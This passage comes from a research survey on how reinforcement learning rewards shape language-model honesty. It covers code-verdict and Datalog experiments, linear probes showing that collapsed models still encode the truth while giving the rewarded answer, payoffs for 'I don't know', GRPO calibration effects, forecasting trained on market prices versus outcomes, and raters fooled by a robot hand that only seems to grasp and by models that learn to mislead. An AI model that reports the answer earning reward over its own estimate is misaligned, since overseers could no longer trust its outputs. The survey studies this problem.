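- $s$ is how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the model treats the two groups independently and about 1 if one shared inclination drives both.

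For the coding model, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. With $\tilde p=0.67$, honesty should rise from the first step only if $r/b$ exceeds about 2.9, which corresponds to $pr/b$ of about 2.1. The run at $pr/b=2$ was just below that threshold. As the model becomes unanimous on the correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks, $\kappa$ falls towards zero, and the simple comparison applies. At $pr/b=1.25$, the model's honesty fell to zero and had recovered to only 39% by step 100.

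When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from training at that same ratio, honesty reached 92% within ten steps, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy. The model also shifted towards "buggy" when the training set contained both kinds of program. At $pr/b=3$ it called 93% of buggy programs buggy, but it called only 45% of correct programs correct, down from 80% before training. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result by Cheng and colleagues, who trained a model to resist agreeing with false mathematical statements. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. A model that rejects more popular errors after training may likewise have become more inclined to call any claim false, so an experiment should also count how often it rejects popular claims that are true.

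### Where honesty broke down

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple comparison on two other tasks. In Datalog, a simple logic language, each instance lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow, which shows that the goal is missing. A program can check both certificates, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for DERIVABLE even without a valid proof, so that it would stand in for CORRECT. They first trained some of the Datalog models with "sharpening", a phase that rewarded only valid certificates and so raised $p$.

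The other task was school arithmetic, where the sure answer was "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three payoffs doesn't change the differences within a group, and it makes the payoff for "I don't know" $b=\lambda$ and the payoff for a correct answer $r=1+\lambda$. The threshold $pr/b=1$ then becomes $\lambda=p/(1-p)$, which is 2.34 for a model that is right on 70.1% of the problems it answers.

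| Task and starting model | $p$ | Nearest $pr/b$ at which every run collapsed | Nearest $pr/b$ at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two-level proofs, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
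| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A run "survived" if at least 60% of its final verdicts on the test cases were honest and "collapsed" if at most 20% were. In arithmetic, the honest verdict is to answer the problem, so a collapsed run claimed ignorance on nearly every problem. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed. The evidence near the threshold is thin because most entries rest on one or two runs. The models were also small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

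Some runs slightly below 1 survived, which the simple comparison does not predict. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call a lottery. On underivable instances, it gave a reward of $r$ for UNDERIVABLE at random, with probability equal to the starting model's $p$, whether or not the certificate was valid. The lottery and the checker therefore gave the same average reward at the start of training. In the nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two were undecided and two collapsed.

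Under the checker, the model got better at writing valid certificates. In the Datalog runs that started at $pr/b=0.95$, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, raising the ratio to about 1.06. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 points of a 12-point gain in validity during training to better certificates and about one point to the model attempting easier instances. Under the lottery, practice did not increase the reward, and the attempts died out. The lottery still depended on the truth, because it rewarded UNDERIVABLE only where that verdict was right. Above the threshold, models trained under it stayed honest (87% and 100% in the two runs). The control therefore isolates the effect of rewarding better proofs and gives little evidence on whether a truthful reward strengthens a model's own belief.

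The same payoffs can also lead to different outputs depending on a model's history. At $r/b=1.39$ on three-level proofs, the original model fell to between 4% and 15% honest by step 40, while the sharpened version stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

### What a probe finds after a collapse

A collapsed Datalog model answers DERIVABLE almost every time. It may no longer distinguish derivable instances from underivable ones, or it may still distinguish them but give the rewarded answer. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's activations on instances labelled derivable or underivable. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models, four trained under the checker and six under the lottery.

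The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so it could not pick up clues from the answer's text, as a probe at the end of a Countdown solution could. The questions also contained few superficial clues, because the researchers had made each underivable instance from a derivable one by changing a single condition in one rule, which kept the facts, the number of rules and the length the same. On the starting model, the probe was 99% accurate.

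In the ten collapsed models the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but the scores of the underivable instances had risen. In runs that ended honest, their average was between −9 and −18, and the probe reads anything above 0 as "derivable". In the collapsed runs the average was between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable instances. At its original cutoff, the probe therefore called 55–98% of underivable instances derivable. A selection of the runs on two-level proofs shows how the shift grows with the collapse:

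| Training | Honest verdicts at the end | Accuracy of a newly fitted probe | Accuracy of the old probe at its old cutoff | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, $pr/b=0.40$ | 0% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 0.916 |
| Checker, $pr/b=0.80$, second run | 0% | 97.5% | 64.2% | 0.976 |
| Lottery, $pr/b=0.95$, second run | 1% | 97.9% | 72.5% | 0.987 |
| Checker, $pr/b=0.93$, second run | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
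| Checker, $pr/b=3.00$ | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The newly fitted probes support this. They were at least 97.5% accurate on models that gave almost every instance the same verdict, and a probe that detected only the verdict could not have reached that accuracy, because the verdict hardly varied. The pattern also held on three-level proofs, where the starting probe was about 90% accurate and the AUROC in six collapsed models was between 0.895 and 0.953.

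A less reassuring reading of the shift past the cutoff is that the reward changed the model's belief as well as its output. If the old probe measures how true a claim seems to the model, then most underivable goals came to seem true to it once it was rewarded for calling them true. The claims kept their order, but the model's estimate of each false one moved towards the rewarded answer.

Choosing between the two depends on what the probe originally detected. Before training, the model gave the right verdict on nearly all instances, so the labels "this goal is derivable" and "the model will answer DERIVABLE" almost always matched. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which the labels are identical and a probe for truth is therefore the same as a probe for the model's action. The Datalog probe may have combined both signals. Training could then have moved only the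 signal for the coming answer and left the truth signal where it was, which would produce the same shift in the combined score.

A still simpler explanation needs only one signal. Suppose the probe reads how strongly the model leans towards answering DERIVABLE. Each instance starts with a different lean, and training adds a similar amount to all the underivable ones. They would keep their order while nearly all of them crossed the cutoff. Bottman and Oblomkov treat the model's verdicts this way in their own simulation of the training. The high AUROC would then show that the model's computation still responds to whether the goal follows, but not that the model holds a belief separate from its inclination to answer DERIVABLE.

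The partly collapsed run in the table is some evidence against this last explanation. That model gave the wrong verdict on 65% of underivable instances. Even if all the old probe's errors fell on underivable instances, it was wrong on only about a quarter of them. The probe was therefore wrong less often than the model on these instances, as we would expect if it detected something besides the coming answer. The comparison is not decisive, because the model's verdict may flip at a different point from the probe's cutoff.

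An experimenter could distinguish the interpretations by fitting the probe on instances where the starting model's answer is wrong, for example because it was told to give the wrong verdict. Another test would be to subtract the shift from a collapsed model's activations and see whether the model answers UNDERIVABLE again. The published results concern only what a probe can decode, so they don't establish whether the model uses the direction.

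It is somewhat surprising that the old direction still worked so well, given the results in Nabi's *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026). In that study, the direction that separates reasoning from factual recall rotated by roughly 63 degrees during GRPO, with an average cosine of only about 0.45 between the old and new directions. The Datalog runs used a low learning rate and most lasted no more than 160 steps, so longer training might have rotated their truth direction as well.

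No one has tried a label-free method on these collapsed models, so the results on them do not show whether the truth is still prominent. A user without labels could not know that the cutoff had moved. With underivable instances averaging +8 and derivable ones +25, for example, a cutoff at 0 calls nearly everything true, while one near +16 separates the groups. Contrast-consistent search might correct part of this shift, because subtracting the average activations removes any shift common to all instances. But here the underivable instances also moved closer to the derivable ones, and subtracting an average cannot restore that distance.

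A complete collapse might make the truth easier to find than a partial one would. A label-free method looks for a feature that divides the instances into two groups, and a verdict that is the same for every instance cannot do that. In a half-collapsed model, the verdict still varies and often differs from the truth, so the method could find the verdict instead. As with Countdown, neither case involves an imitated human view. The experiments compare the model's estimate with the answer that earns reward, which is closer to a prediction of what the grader will accept than of what people would say.

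### Paying for "I don't know"

A model's claim of ignorance is another verdict that a checker cannot confirm. Most verifiable rewards give it zero, the same as a wrong answer ($b = 0$ in the notation above), so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), reinforcement learning on answerable problems cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer unanswerable arithmetic problems from 0.30 to 0.08. Bottman and Oblomkov report that adding unanswerable problems to training and rewarding refusal only on those restored the refusal rate.

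Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that many reported gains come partly from turning abstentions into confident answers. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unattempted, and DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained further with reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%. R1 was also better calibrated on those questions, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.317.

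Tu and colleagues' smaller models show a different pattern. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unattempted, a version trained on another model's written reasoning left 76, and a reinforcement-learning model of the same size left 63. Most of the drop therefore came with supervised training on examples. Accuracy on the shared questions stayed at about 17%, while the calibration gap rose from 0.591 to 0.640 with supervised training and was 0.600 in the reinforcement-learning model. Tu and colleagues say that the costs are not unique to verifiable rewards, and their figures do not support attributing all the lost caution to such rewards.

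Developers can also change the payoffs. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, paid +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an admission of ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. That is the arithmetic reward above with $\lambda=1$, so answering pays on average when the model is right more than half the time. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual questions, supplying retrieved documents with each, and compared this reward with one that paid −1 for both ignorance and error:

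| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Ignorance pays the same as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ignorance pays 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Giving a reward of 0 for admitting ignorance halved the errors but lost a few correct answers. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model admitted ignorance 84.5% of the time, while some of the accuracy-trained models were wrong on nearly all. The training also carried over to school arithmetic, where the model abstained on only 2.7% of problems and accuracy rose slightly. The main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is the quantity that the training rewards, so a high score partly reflects training on the measure itself. The drop in errors is the firmer result, and it held with three different language models as judges.

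Wei and colleagues also found signs that the model had some information about what it didn't know before fine-tuning. When they took a majority vote over more of its sampled answers, it made fewer errors and abstained more often. Ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy removed most of that benefit. They also tried estimating in advance which questions the model couldn't answer and rewarding it for abstaining on those, but this did not improve on the three-way reward. They think the estimates became outdated as the model learned.

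A penalty that is too harsh also destroys the signal, because the model stops answering. When Bottman and Oblomkov set the arithmetic penalty at four times the threshold, the model claimed ignorance on at least 99% of test problems, including every one that it had solved in all eight samples before training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports that the typical probability of answering collapsed within ten steps under an error penalty. By then the reward's gradient was zero, compared with 108 at the same step in a control run, and the term that normally pulls a model back towards its starting version had almost vanished too. Once a model stops answering, GRPO has no answers to reinforce. A model's "I don't know" can therefore reflect the size of the penalty rather than what the model knows.

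The standard version of GRPO can distort a model's confidence because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) traces overconfident predictions of random outcomes to this step. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, half the group predicts it with 70% confidence and the other half with 99%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The average reward is −0.61 for the 70% prediction and −1.39 for the 99% prediction, so training should favour the 70% prediction. But after the division, the half with the higher reward scores +1 and the other half −1, however large the difference was. The 99% prediction gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training favours it instead. Without the division, the predictions in the paper's experiments stayed calibrated.

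The same division can cancel the effect of a larger penalty for errors. If seven of eight answers admit ignorance and one is wrong, the wrong answer's scaled score is the same whether the penalty is 1 or 10. Bottman and Oblomkov left the division out. They calculate that including it on two-level Datalog would have lowered the threshold from $pr/b=1$ to about 0.77, but they ran no training to test this.

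## Forecasts trained on events or on market prices

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, whereas no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct. Before the outcome is known, people may bet on it in a *prediction market* such as Polymarket, where a share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A share price of 40 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 40%.

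Developers can therefore train a forecasting model to predict either the market price, which aggregates human beliefs, or the *resolution*, which records whether the event happened. A model rewarded for matching prices learns to predict the beliefs of a crowd with money at stake, whereas one rewarded on resolutions gains by departing from the crowd when its own estimate is better.

### The Brier score

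The usual reward for forecasts comes from the *Brier score*. If a model gives an event the probability $p$, and the outcome $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is $(p-o)^2$. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 therefore does best by reporting 0.3. Its expected score is then 0.21, compared with 0.22 for reporting 0.4 and 0.30 for reporting 0.

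Scores with this property are called *strictly proper*, and some natural alternatives lack it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.3 and only 0.30 by reporting 0, so training on this penalty would push it to round down.

The term $q(1-q)$ also makes some sets of questions harder than others, however good the forecaster. For this reason, Lu (2025) cautions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable.

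### How much one outcome teaches

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.3, its share trades at 0.4, and the model forecasts 0.4. If the reward measures closeness to the price, the model already gets the maximum reward, so training preserves its error of 0.1. Training would also move a model that started at 0.3 up to 0.4.

When the reward is the negative Brier score on the resolution, the push on the forecast is the slope of $-(p-o)^2$, which is $2(o-p)$. At $p=0.4$ the push is +1.2 if the event happens and −0.8 if it doesn't, so on average it is

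$$0.3\times1.2-0.7\times0.8=-0.2.$$

The expected push is down, towards 0.3, but three times in ten the event happens and the reward pushes the forecast up. The variance of the push is $4\times0.3\times0.7=0.84$, so its average over $n$ independent questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.84/n}$. The standard error equals the size of the expected push, 0.2, when $n=0.84/0.04=21$. With that many questions, the average push still has the wrong sign about 15% of the time. It takes 84 questions for the expected push to be two standard errors from zero. If the price were 0.32 instead of 0.4, it would take 525 questions to reach one standard error.

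The crowd has to make the same error on all of these questions, for example because traders overestimate the probability of a whole class of events. Training on outcomes can correct errors the crowd repeats but does little about a mistake it makes once. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't help, because all eight forecasts in a GRPO group are scored against the same outcome.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) lists thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes as sources of error in market prices. Some of these errors cancel out in training. If similar events with a chance of 0.3 trade at 0.2 half the time and at 0.4 the other half, a model trained on these prices that cannot tell the two groups apart does best by forecasting 0.3. But training on prices passes on the errors that traders make consistently, because a model can learn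 to predict them.

### Training a model to match the market

Levy (2025) tried both targets on small models in an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. To isolate the effect of noise, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. Levy rewarded one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for coming close to the answer. For another copy, Levy replaced the answer with a random draw, so that an answer of 30 became 100 with 30% probability and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a control copy only for the format of its reply.

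After 512 examples, the copy trained on exact answers solved about 75% of the problems, the copy trained on random draws about 65%, and the control about 67.5%. Levy concludes that the noise did harm. But the copy trained on random draws trailed the control by only one standard deviation of the random-draw runs, so it is safer to conclude that the model learned nothing useful from 512 draws.

Levy then trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Each prompt contained a question and a news summary written by another model. The reward was the negative cross-entropy between the forecast $p$ and the market price $m$:

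$$m\ln p+(1-m)\ln(1-p).$$

Average cross-entropy fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 1.00 to 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored 0.62. On that basis, the thesis describes the smallest model as a better forecaster than Sonnet.

The comparison measures agreement with a crowd, because the market price is the target in both training and testing, and the resolutions are not used. In the example above, a forecaster who reports the true chance of 0.3 has a cross-entropy of 0.696 with the price of 0.4, while one who copies the price has a lower cross-entropy, 0.673, even though its forecast is wrong by 0.1. Only the eventual outcomes could show whether Sonnet was closer to the truth than the trained models. Prices in busy markets are usually good forecasts, so a model whose forecasts are close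 to them is probably a decent forecaster, but the thesis shows only that it is good at predicting market prices.

The trained models' forecasts sometimes differed from the crowd's by mistake. One market asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July. The news summary misstated events and concluded that the ceasefire had broken. The model gave a probability of 100%, while the market was at 0.6%.

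Levy tried training on resolutions, using questions from other forecasting sites and a tool for reading old versions of Wikipedia articles, but the models settled on answering 50% to every question. Levy blames noise in the outcomes. However, the questions, information and tools all differed from those in the Polymarket experiment, so the arithmetic test is the only controlled comparison of the two targets.

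### How GRPO distorts a probability

Levy also used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* traced overconfidence to this division. The division distorts forecasts under the Brier score too.

If a group of forecasts clusters around the true chance of 0.3, the push on them is 1.4 upwards when the event happens and 0.6 downwards when it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these pushes cancel. The division makes both pushes about the same size, and the downward push comes 70% of the time, so the forecasts drift towards 0.

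Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, worked out where such training leads when a question has any number of possible outcomes. In very large groups, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update aims at

$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

instead of the true chance $q(k)$ of outcome $k$. Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the forecasts' scores when $k$ occurs. In the example the two standard deviations are in the ratio 1.4 to 0.6, so the target for "yes" is 0.155. Once the forecast has fallen to 0.155, the target is about 0.07. With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues point out, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

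They tested this by training the same model with and without the division. With the division, the model's probabilistic scores steadily worsened over training, and its forecasts became too extreme. Its top choice was still right about as often. The model ranked the outcomes about equally well but gave them inaccurate probabilities.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect on real events. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were that extreme, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

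In a note added to the thesis later, Levy regrets keeping the division and says that this weakens the results on outcome training. But the division doesn't obviously explain those results, because it tends to push forecasts to the extremes, and the forecasts of Levy's models moved back to 50%.

### Models trained on what happened

Other projects trained on the resolutions of more questions, several of them without the division, and their forecasts did improve. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news reports. Each question came with headlines from before the forecast date. They used each question only once, in date order, because by a second pass the model would already have been trained on the outcomes. Their most accurate version used ReMax, a relative of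 GRPO that subtracts a learned baseline, and combined seven forecasts per question. Its Brier score on 1,265 later questions was 0.190, down from 0.215 for the untrained model. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports a 27% better Brier score for a 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way.

These models read evidence that someone else had collected. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to gather its own. The model could search the web, read pages and look up time series, and filters removed anything published after the date of the forecast. It trained on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with the market price hidden. Training reduced its calibration gap from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

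Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, left outcomes out of the reward. Another language model, which doesn't know what happened, scores each stretch of the forecaster's research for well-aimed searches, reliable evidence and justified changes of probability. Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes do not show whether a forecast came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. In 150 attempts at 30 live questions, forecasts with flawed reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as the rest. This finding also weakens the case for their method, because it suggests that the flaws it penalises make little difference to accuracy.

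| Test questions | Trained model | Best other model | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 1,265 questions | 0.190 | 0.202 (o1) | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues, all 265 questions | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |
| Afifi and colleagues, 104 undecided questions | 0.274 | 0.281 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.232 |
| Chai and colleagues, 126 Polymarket questions | 0.147 | 0.153 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 0.134 |

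The figures are Brier scores, and the crowd's is better in every row. Chai and colleagues' model came closest to the crowd, although its reward was based on another model's assessment of its reasoning. Most of the forecasting model's improvement came before it was trained on any reward, when supervised training on examples and a better way of managing its notes lowered its score from 0.221 to 0.162.

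Afifi and colleagues stress that their model's lead over the other models is widest on undecided questions, those priced between 0.30 and 0.70. The crowd is still well ahead on these. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 on them, better than any model in the comparison, and would also have beaten the trained model on the full set of 265 questions.

Their margins over Claude Opus 4.5, 0.002 and 0.007, are too small to interpret. On Turtel and colleagues' 1,265 questions, a gap of 0.011 was just statistically significant and one of 0.010 was not. If forecasts vary about as much in the smaller set, a gap would have to be roughly 0.024 on 265 questions, or roughly 0.04 on 104, to be significant.

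Ye and colleagues trained their model, AlphaBet, on 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates each, which gave 3,965 training forecasts. All forecasts of an event were scored against the same outcome. This shows the model the same event with more and less information, but it averages out luck less well than 3,965 separate events would. Many of the questions have several options, and their Brier score sums the squared errors over all options, so it can reach 2. Training lowered the score on the test events from 0.731 to 0.626. Training with one date per event lowered it only to 0.668, and the extra dates helped most on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

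Ye and colleagues compared AlphaBet with the crowd using the logarithm of the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred. The crowd's average lead was 0.726 before training and 0.399 after. This means traders typically gave the actual outcome about twice the probability that the untrained model gave it, and about one and a half times what the trained model gave it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high setting, trailed the crowd by 0.364.

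Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, describes how Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The model received research notes prepared in advance, and the reward was the Brier score. Mantic scored the forecasts on a logarithmic scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro. This means the typical (geometric average) probability the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 65% to about 69%. Without the research notes and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

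Test answers may have leaked into this study's training data. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, so notes for a later training question could mention how a test event turned out. Turtel et al. and Afifi et al. avoided this by testing only on questions that resolved after the training questions.

### When the forecaster disagrees with the crowd

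A model can have a worse Brier score than the market and still be right about whether the price is too high or too low. Suppose the true chance is 0.55, the price is 0.50 and the model forecasts 0.80. The model is off by 0.25 and the price by 0.05, so the price has the better expected score. But anyone who buys a share at 51 cents because the model's forecast is higher gains 4 cents on average. The size of the model's error worsens its Brier score but doesn't affect this bet, which depends only on the forecast being above the price.

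Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on whichever side the model's forecast favoured for each of the 1,265 questions, at the market price plus a cent for costs. The trained model would have earned $52 on an outlay of $433, and o1 would have earned $39. Almost all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied. Where the market was highly confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

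This is the best evidence here that a model trained on outcomes can disagree with the crowd and be right. But the simulation assumes that a buyer could always have traded at the last quoted price plus a cent, which may not hold in thinly traded markets. The untrained model also made money, so some of the useful disagreement existed before training.

When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, every model moved towards the crowd. Their Brier scores were between 0.186 and 0.215, against the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075 for the frontier models and by about 0.04 for the 35-billion-parameter model, whether trained or not. These differences were several times larger than any effect of training. Copying the price is sensible for a forecaster that is less accurate than the market, so an outcome reward would encourage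 it.

In one of their published runs, the trained model had tools for looking up the market price but never called them. Asked whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, it submitted a probability of 0.20. Claude Opus 4.5, working without the price, submitted 0.35. The crowd's estimate was 0.11, and the meeting did not take place. Both models were therefore further from the outcome than the crowd was, though the trained model was closer than Opus.

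The other projects provide less evidence. Ye and colleagues report how far their model trails the crowd on average, but not how it performs on the questions where the two differ most. Mantic says its trained model is as accurate as the frontier models but decorrelated from them, and the model gets 40% of the weight in the best combination of five forecasts. This shows that it differs from other language models. But Mantic doesn't compare it with a human crowd on the test questions, and a model could differ from Gemini 3 Pro by being closer to the crowd.

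### Stated probabilities and internal estimates

Levy, Turtel and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues and Mantic scored the probabilities that the models wrote and did not probe their activations, so all the evidence from these forecasters concerns outputs. Afifi and colleagues also prompted their model to state its current belief at each step. In the Iran run, this belief fell to 0.08, jumped to 0.75 when the model read that negotiations were under way, and dropped to 0.20 once it noticed that mediators were handling them. This record is easy to follow, but it is still text that the model wrote in response to a prompt.

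Ye and colleagues came closer to separating changes in the model's estimates from changes in its research. They gave the model the same sets of articles before and after training and asked for forecasts without further searching. The trained version scored about 0.06 better. The articles it had collected also improved the scores of every model that read them, including models from other companies, but by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

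The trained version also did better with no articles, scoring 0.765 against 0.801. Giving every option the same probability scores 0.771 on this benchmark, so the model may have learned to hedge when it lacks information rather than learned something about the world.

The nearest result on factual beliefs comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions written from daily news. After training, the model hallucinated less on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer or lowering its stated confidence, so this does not establish that its view of any fact changed.

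Forecasting allows a direct test of the two signals because the human view is a published number. An experimenter could ask a model for its own probability on each question and the price it expects the market to show, both before and after training on resolutions. If the reward favours the model's own belief, its probability should move towards the outcomes and away from its guess at the price, especially on questions where that guess is accurate but the crowd is wrong. The experimenter could also use these questions to fit one probe to the price and another to the resolution. Fitting the price probe would take far fewer questions, for the same reason that Levy's models learned faster from prices.

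## Training on human ratings

Human raters judge an answer by reading it, so their ratings, unlike a market price, can depend on how well it is written. A model trained on ratings can therefore earn more reward by agreeing with what people already believe or by writing persuasively. The reverse of the claim about outcome rewards is that RLHF makes a model's prediction of the raters' approval more salient than its own belief. Approval overlaps with the human view the model imitates, but the two can differ, because people can approve an answer on a subject they had no opinion about.

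### What a reward model learns

A reward model can learn from raters' choices between two responses to the same prompt. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, give the usual loss for a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and the fraction is the probability the model gives to the choice raters made. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If raters prefer answer A to answer B three times in four, the loss is lowest when A's score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than B's. The loss has no term for whether A is correct, so a false answer that raters prefer three times in four gets the same lead as a true answer preferred equally often.

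The reward model also imitates the raters imperfectly. Li and colleagues' reward model matched human rankings on 69% of held-out response pairs, so a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's quirks as well as the raters' mistakes.

### Ratings of what the rater believes happened

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe mathematically how a person with sensible values can reward the wrong behaviour. They assume that the person cares about certain features of what the AI did. Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is present in the behaviour $\xi$, and let $R$ list how much the person values each one. The true worth of the behaviour is

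$$G(\xi)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda(\xi)_\omega R_\omega.$$

The person sees only an observation $o$, such as a video, and forms a belief $\epsilon(o)$ about how strongly each feature is present. The feedback is therefore

$$G_O(o)=\sum_{\omega}\epsilon(o)_\omega R_\omega.$$

Both formulas contain the same values $R$, so any difference between them comes from the person's mistaken beliefs. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré cite, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked like it was grasping it, so they rated it well.

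Human ratings can be wrong even when the rater sees everything. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who can read a whole proof but can't tell whether it is correct. Suppose a rater values a correct answer at 1 and a wrong one at 0. The rater thinks answer A, which is correct but terse, is 60% likely to be right, and answer B, which is wrong but fluent, is 90% likely to be right. The feedback is then 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, although their true values are 1 and 0.

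If developers knew what the rater believed, they could treat the feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. A good rating for the robot video would then teach the robot that grasping the ball is good, instead of teaching it to hover in front of the ball. This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If a rater always takes confident answers to be correct and hesitant ones to be wrong, developers can learn from the ratings only how much the rater values confidence and correctness together, not how much the rater would value a confident answer that the rater knew was false.

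Lang and Forré tentatively suggest that large pretrained models could help supply the missing account of what raters believe. The human view that the model imitates would then be useful for interpreting ratings, and the reward would no longer push the model to repeat that view.

Raters' opinions of the AI also affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training a less capable car on that preference could make it drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, priming people about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Similarly, a rater who thinks a chatbot is reliable may approve claims they would question from a stranger.

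### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to exploit such mistakes. They used two tasks with answer keys so they could measure correctness separately from approval.

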